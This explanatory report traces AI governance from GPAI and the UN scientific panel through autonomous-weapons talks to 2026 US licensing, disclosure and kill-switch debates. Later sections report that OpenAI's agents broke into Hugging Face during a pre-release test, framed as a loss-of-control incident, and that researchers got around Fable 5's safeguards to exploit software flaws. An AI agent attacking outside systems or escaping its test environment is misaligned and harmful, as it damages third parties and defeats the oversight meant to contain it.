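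The Trump administration feared that the panel would concentrate on regulation and hamper American innovation, but it changed its mind and joined in May 2020, after a year of negotiations. Michael Kratsios, by then the White House's chief technology officer, said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that the new body "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*. Bloomberg's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China* reported that he also wanted democracies to counter China's use of AI for surveillance.

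The panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) attributes the name change to the administration's dislike of any association with the climate panel. But GPAI clearly came from the 2018 proposal. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* describes the launch as the result of two years of work to carry out the Canada-France statement.

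### Why GPAI had little influence

GPAI started work in June 2020. Its experts formed four working groups, which GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* lists as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The groups published reports and ran small projects. In 2021, for example, they advised governments on using AI to deal with climate change.

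According to Brookings, many experts had joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) expecting to help make policy. But the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should make policy and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts were frustrated and produced little that anyone used. Meanwhile the OECD, which hosted GPAI's secretariat, produced work that legislators used, including its definition of AI.

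Money was another problem. Canada and France each ran a centre that organised the working groups. Other governments had little say over the work and found it nearly impossible to fund a foreign government's centre. Contributions were mostly small or voluntary, and staff kept leaving. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

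GPAI grew from 15 to 29 members in four years. But its agreement with the OECD was due to expire at the end of 2023, and talks on a new one failed. The members extended the old agreement by six months and considered moving the secretariat elsewhere, then chose to merge with the OECD's own AI work (GPAI, 2024). They announced the merger in New Delhi in July 2024. The combined partnership kept GPAI's name and included 44 countries at the time (OECD, 2024).

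Under the merger plan, experts take part in meetings without a vote, and governments must approve a report by consensus before it can carry the GPAI name. These rules restrict the experts, but they cannot fully explain GPAI's weakness, because governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The IPCC has a big advantage because governments negotiating climate treaties need an agreed account of the science. Nobody was negotiating an AI treaty that depended on GPAI's reports.

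The partnership still exists. According to GPAI (2026), ministers meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members. They also discussed plans for data on computing capacity, a policy toolkit and a voluntary scheme in which AI companies report on their own safety practices.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff. For the first full edition, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated advisers, but Bengio and the other authors had the final say over the text. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

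The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as the loss of many jobs. It does not recommend policies, but legislators appear to have used it. California's rules on reporting AI incidents drew on the report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy specialists, some of whom said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. These remarks are anonymous, so they are weaker evidence than a citation in the law would be.

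The report avoided some of GPAI's difficulties. Its writers knew from the beginning that policy was not their job, and they had one document to write, a deadline before each summit, and staff from an institute with a stable budget.

### The UN panel

A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in 2024. Governments committed to a panel and an annual conference that September in the Global Digital Compact. Leila Minkara, of the UN information centre in Washington, calls the present panel a direct product of the advisory body's recommendation.

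The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits them to non-military AI. The panel must publish one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase already used in a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025). It can also publish shorter briefs on particular topics. The panel reviews existing research and has no power to demand information from companies.

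The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretary-general proposes all 40 after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates. His list included two Americans, two Chinese, and experts from Iran, Israel and Uganda, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

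This time the Assembly held a vote, approving the list by 117 to 2 on 12 February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the experts was Russian. The other 72 members did not vote. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and objected to the way Guterres had chosen its members.

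The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as its chairs and published its first report on 1 July. Its *Preliminary Report* covers subjects from economics to child safety. It warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do, and that by the time governments have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

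Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need reports that take account of politics, but scientists need freedom from political pressure to be credible.

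The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. In September it published a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributes the incident to a combination of agents with a harmful goal, their ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The IPCC takes several years to complete each full assessment, which would be far too slow for AI.

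### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new annual conference, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum to include all 193 UN members, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

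Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments prioritised building up countries' own skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. Many countries have few advanced computers and no frontier AI company, which helps explain the difference.

In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the first two dialogues produce a worldwide framework for evaluating frontier models. In a United Nations transcript, a session chair recalled that Guterres had asked in Geneva for common standards for these systems and common ways to verify them.

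The meeting produced neither. Its main result was an 18-page summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the areas where the chairs saw agreement emerging, including the promise of AI for development and the need to invest in poorer countries' capacity. But according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs admitted that governments still disagreed about the "institutional forms" of AI governance.

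The chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of finding "common understandings" on priorities before governments review the Global Digital Compact that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes agreement more difficult. At the September review, governments will also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

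### The laboratory and the inspectors in 2026

No international laboratory builds frontier models for its member countries. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen compared a European plan for very large AI computing centres to CERN. The plan was to rent computing power to researchers and companies within Europe, who would keep what they built, so it had little in common with Marcus's project apart from the CERN name.

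China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters probably in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Some specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion saw it as mostly for show.

The idea of an atomic agency for AI got its most prominent support in 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres said in June that he favoured the idea, but that only member states could create such an agency. In 2024, his advisory body declined to recommend one for the time being.

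As of December 2026, there is still no international AI agency of the kind proposed. The network of safety institutes compares ways of testing models but cannot enter a laboratory without permission. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires countries to protect human rights and report on how they do so, but it does not provide for inspectors.

### Why governments accepted panels but not inspectors

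One explanation is that governments are willing to share evidence because it doesn't oblige them to act. Under the definition Erdélyi and Goldsmith use, law is harder when its rules are more precise, when countries are more strongly obliged to follow them, and when an outside body has the authority to interpret and apply them. Inspectors need a precise rule to check, a country that must let them in, and the authority to decide whether it has complied, while a scientific panel can work without any of these.

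The American record on GPAI supports this explanation, since the United States joined only after it was sure the body would not make policy. The explanation fits the vote of February 2026 less well, because the United States opposed the UN panel even though it was just as powerless. The vote also shows why a panel is easier to create than a body with inspectors. The other countries could appoint 40 scientists to review published research without American consent, but they would need that consent to inspect an American data centre.

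The other explanation is that inspectors would have had nothing definite to inspect. The atomic agency's inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, but in 2018 nobody could have written a comparable list of things to measure in AI. The regulator for "all applications" that Chidambaram proposed would have had to cover everything from chess programs to weapons.

That explanation was much stronger in 2018 than it is now. Frontier models need very large data centres, and the EU already uses the number of operations in a training run as a legal threshold. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Inspectors with access to those two countries could reach about nine-tenths of that computing power.

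Inspectors would still have to know what to look for, because a data centre's size does not show what its computers are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any public release. The UN panel thinks the problem is shifting from models to agents, so safety checks must also cover the system around a model. Inspectors might therefore have to examine training methods, the agents' instructions and the barriers between a test network and the internet. Governments have not agreed which problems in these areas would count as violations.

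The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that inspections depend more on governments' consent than on having something to measure. Uranium was as easy to weigh when the agency was founded in 1957 as it is today, but its inspectors got the much larger task of checking all the nuclear material in most countries only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. By then, governments without nuclear weapons had promised not to acquire them, and inspectors could check whether they kept that promise. An international agreement to slow AI development, which some have called for, would give AI inspectors a similar job, but the United States and China would both have to sign it.

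## 2013–2026: The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue cover only civilian AI. Governments have discussed AI weapons separately since 2013, when campaigners began asking for a treaty to ban weapons that choose their own targets. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for treaty negotiations, but a conference the following month ended without starting them.

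### What makes a weapon autonomous

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This excludes remotely piloted drones, because a pilot decides what to hit. It includes some guns that warships have carried since the 1980s, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own because a sailor would react too slowly.

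Campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that the British group Article 36 promoted from 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition. In most versions, a commander must know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to predict what it will attack, and must be able to stop it.

Requiring a person to approve each strike may not be enough to catch mistakes. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked as a target by a computer program, which would leave little time to find an error. Israel's army disputed the report. The program was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the strikes.

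### A moratorium and two letters

Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, initially asked for a halt to autonomous weapons instead of a permanent ban. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked each country to stop making, buying and using them until governments had agreed on a framework for them. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, governments first discussed the subject in an international forum when they debated his report that May. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had started a month earlier, wanted a permanent ban. Britain opposed both the halt and the ban because it thought existing law was sufficient.

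AI researchers joined the campaign in July 2015 with an open letter, *Autonomous Weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would still have allowed ships' defensive guns. The institute counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed.

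In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the governments that were about to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons. The founders warned that dictators and terrorists could use these weapons and that hackers could take them over. They asked governments only to "find a way to protect us all", though newspapers reported the letter as a call for a ban. The letter came out on the day the experts were due to meet for the first time, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because some countries had not paid their contributions.

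### The arguments over a ban

Heyns's main legal argument was about accountability. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so if a weapon kills civilians in a way that neither its commander nor its programmer expected, a court may have nobody to convict. He also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines.

The researchers in 2015 were more worried about proliferation. They expected autonomous weapons to become as common as Kalashnikov rifles because the weapons need no rare materials. Autonomy also removes a limit on mass killing. An attack with 10,000 piloted drones needs thousands of willing pilots, but a few people could launch 10,000 autonomous drones.

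Opponents of a ban answer that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. Some also think machines could spare civilians, because software does not panic or take revenge. Whether they would depends heavily on where an army uses them. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 people in a town, 100 of them fighters. It recognises 95% of the fighters but mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters. It would select 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so 84% of its targets would be civilians. Over a trench full of soldiers, the same software would make few such mistakes. This difference supports strict limits on where the weapons are used and what they target more than it supports having no new rules.

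Verification is a harder problem. A software update could make a piloted drone autonomous, and an inspector would see no difference from the outside. Supporters of a ban can point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which also has no inspectors. But armies gave up little by renouncing those lasers, whereas autonomous drones are very useful to them because they can keep working after the enemy jams their radio links.

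### Talks in which every country has a veto

Governments hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the countries that join it. But the members decide by consensus, so one country's objection can stop the others from starting negotiations or adopting a protocol, even though that country would not have to join it.

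Informal meetings began in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members created the expert group in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

Many governments then moved from a complete ban to a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed a version in 2021. It would treat these examples differently:

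| Weapon | Treatment under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone with a remote pilot who chooses the target | Outside the proposal |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Legal, with limits on its targets, area and time of use |
| Drone that circles for an hour and attacks any military radar it detects | Legal, with the same kinds of limits |
| Drone that searches a town for armed men | Banned, because it targets people |
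| Weapon that changes how it selects targets after launch | Banned if nobody can adequately predict its effects |

In 2022, France, Germany and several other European countries suggested a narrower ban that would cover only weapons operating completely outside human control and a chain of command. A drone that searches for and attacks people on a commander's orders might remain legal.

In 2023 the members asked the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding.

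### Google's promise and Anthropic's contract

Companies could limit their own work without waiting for the talks. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to work on weapons. The promise was broader than the ban that campaigners wanted, because it also covered piloted weapons and any other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Google kept the right to do other military work.

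When Google dropped the promise in February 2025, Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the announcement. He and James Manyika, another Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with their governments on national security.

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department later asked for permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such weapons might eventually be important for defence, but that current models were too unreliable. Defense officials replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product.

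On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from military work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

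OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. Under the agreement, OpenAI's models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. That limit depends partly on rules the department can rewrite. Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the department changed its rules, and the government was willing to lose Anthropic as a supplier rather than agree.

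### Votes in New York, drones in Ukraine

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the issue there in 2023. These were the votes in its disarmament committee:

| Year | Request | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
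| 2025 | Finish the experts' text, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | Move to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3 and 164 to 6. None of them required any country to negotiate. The United States supported the first two. After Trump returned to office, it opposed the next two.

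Over the same period, the wars in Ukraine and elsewhere made drones central to fighting. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites a remark by Hegseth that drones caused most of a recent year's casualties in Ukraine. But that figure includes drones with human pilots, so it does not measure autonomous killing. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to activists, armies have used drones that strike independently in only a few cases.

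Radio jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software choose targets. Some Ukrainian drones let a pilot choose a target, then steer themselves over the last stretch if the signal fails. If the pilot has also chosen the moment of attack, such a drone probably falls outside the experts' definition. A drone that loses its signal before the pilot has found a target can continue its mission only if software chooses the target.

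The fighting made the issue more urgent, and support for negotiations grew. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text in September 2025. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The fighting also made countries that feel threatened by Russia more cautious, and Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states abstained in the 2024 committee vote. The talks required consensus, so the extra supporters could not make up for American and Russian opposition.

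### The review conference of November 2026

The experts finished their text on 4 September 2026. It called for limits on targets, area and duration, and for a way to stop a weapon where feasible. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was missing from the final text.

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described the rival plans in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. Another proposal allowed until 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, because governments could revise it easily and apply it without ratification.

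Russia blocked the agenda on the first day over the European Union's right to speak, so the whole conference took place informally. Løvold (2026), of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, described the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 am on Saturday 21 November, under the draft, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone from the draft.

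The members then agreed on these terms:

- The experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it is binding.
- They will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028.
- In 2028 they will report to the members and recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The conference extended the talks without starting treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement". The decision goes further than the 2023 instructions because the experts must now write the document itself, not just its elements. However, Russia or the United States can still block the 2028 recommendation and any protocol that follows. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

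Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, and Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that they were increasingly willing to do so if talks there remained blocked. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it by majority vote days later. A treaty on autonomous weapons could pass in the same way, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Members can also leave a treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the one banning anti-personnel landmines because of the threat from Russia.

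### The demand in national policy

No major military power has declared the moratorium Heyns wanted. The requirement for human control has had more success, usually in a weaker form. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review some of them before development and again before use.

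Other governments have made narrower promises. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, though it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones, as 日本時事新聞 reported. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not extend the principle to conventional weapons such as drones and missiles.

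## 2023–2026: Licensing and the power to block a model

Congress did not take up Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an agency that could keep dangerous software off the market. In 2023, the head of OpenAI asked senators for a similar agency.

### Altman's request

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States needed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto other computers. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the FDA's review of drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular risky uses, which existing agencies could enforce.

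In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. It therefore proposed safety standards, a register of frontier developers and a regulator with enforcement powers, possibly including licensing. As an example of a threshold for deciding which projects to regulate, it gave 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. Developers know that number before training, when they don't yet know what the model will be able to do.

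The European threshold is a tenth as high, and both thresholds become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and a regulator still using the 10^26 threshold would miss it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Developers of models above it had to report their training runs and safety test results, but did not need permission to release anything. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

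In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a licensing body. Two years later they introduced a bill to keep models trained with more than 10^26 operations off the market unless the developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who released such a model anyway would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress did not pass the bill.

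### The case for approval rules

The best argument for approval rules has more to do with the evidence companies must produce than with the products regulators can ban. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, that the agency's control over market entry changed how companies did research. They ran careful trials because they could not sell a drug without them.

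An FDA review of older drugs gives a rough measure of how much difference this made. Until 1962, companies had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe. Congress then required proof that drugs worked, and the FDA reviewed the ones it had already allowed onto the market. By 1984 it had considered 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about 30%, ineffective, which doctors had not discovered in years of prescribing them.

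The AI Now Institute reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The FDA has the most influence before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its approval, and much less afterwards. American regulators of AI usually get involved after the product is on sale. The study also noted that a drug has to help patients with a particular disease, whereas nobody has defined what a general-purpose model must do to count as effective.

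### Delay, incumbents and the missing test

An approval rule delays good products as well as bad ones. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and some AI companies release several models in that time. Congress gave the agency deadlines in 1992 to speed up drug reviews. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator with a 30-day deadline might have the same problem.

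Critics also suspected that large companies wanted licences to keep competitors out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry and would not stop dangerous models for long, because the cost of building them keeps falling. The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies. That protects start-ups that build on other people's models, but not those that want to train their own frontier models. Research on the FDA gives the critics some support. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2010 that the first drugs for a disease tend to get through review faster than later ones, and that this can happen even when the regulator does not want to favour anyone.

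The objection that there is no agreed test is harder to answer. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell explained why copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier models. A pill stays the same after approval, but companies keep updating a model and customers connect it to other software, so it is unclear what the regulator would be approving. The harms are also so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell thought governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests.

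Much of the science of drug trials developed because companies needed the FDA's approval. Without a similar requirement for AI, companies have less reason to pay for better tests, so a legislature that waits for perfect ones may wait a long time. If it acts early, officials will have to approve or refuse models on evidence they know is weak. The people who want licensing now mostly think that acting too early is easier to correct than waiting too long.

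### Medical software and Chinese chatbots

Regulators already approve some AI products. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most went through "clearance", in which the maker shows that a device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which had no comparable predecessor. The program detects diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, and no specialist has to check its result. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a plan for future changes to a device, so the maker doesn't need new approval for each planned update.

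These reviews work because the question is narrow. Eye specialists can examine the same photographs and say whether the program was right. No comparable panel exists for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and might help someone make a weapon.

China reviews general-purpose chatbots anyway. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing before some services open to the public. The numbers below come from a technical standard that the government's cybersecurity committee published in February 2024:

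1. The company works out whether the rules apply. They cover public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, but not research or tools for a company's own staff.
2. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of the training data. At least 96% must be acceptable.
3. The company puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.
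4. The company sends the provincial internet regulator its assessment, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked words, its test questions and its rules for labelling data.
5. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the service, then pass the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
6. If the officials are satisfied, the company gets a filing number, displays it in the product and can launch.

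This registration is effectively an approval requirement, because a company can't launch without a number. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. DeepSeek and its rivals have released strong models under these rules, so prior review does not have to stop an industry.

It is less useful as an example of how to catch catastrophic risks. The standard's list of unacceptable content begins with anything that violates "core socialist values", and most of the test concerns what a chatbot says. A model could pass the test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The exemption for internal use would also exclude a model that does damage before its release.

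### California's veto and the disclosure laws

In the United States, California came closest to restricting the release of models. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million.

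The bill did not require developers to get a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued those who got it wrong. An earlier version would have set up a state office to supervise them, but legislators removed the office in August 2024 after companies including Anthropic objected. OpenAI still opposed the bill and said Congress should deal with the subject.

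Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the bill's criteria, but legislators could have addressed it by adding a test of capabilities. Newsom instead asked a group of experts to advise him.

The law that followed, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It mainly requires disclosure and gives no official the power to stop a release. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, follow it and report on each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

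New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators had agreed to replace much of the text with rules like California's. From January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for a repeated violation. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

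Even disclosure laws met opposition in Washington. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year halt to state AI regulation, but in December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states that kept them. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remained in force. Five House Democrats introduced a bill to cancel the order (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*).

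### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

The voluntary federal review of frontier models began with Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). A separate framework was to set out the details of the review.

The same month, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release anyway. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let it find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department then put export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in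 real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and access to both models was restored.

The government had not published the framework by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. It was also unclear whether companies could share their models with foreign governments as well. This arrangement may be worse for companies than a statute. Tutt's agency would have had to set standards and give applicants a decision. In the summer of 2026, developers could not look up what they had to prove, and they knew that the government had recently taken two models off the market.

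In early December, the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the September accord, which is still non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

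### The Hugging Face break-in reaches Congress

Legislators were already working on a federal law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

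One of the models in the break-in had not been released, so a rule that applied only at the point of sale would not have covered it. Days later, on 23 July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models.

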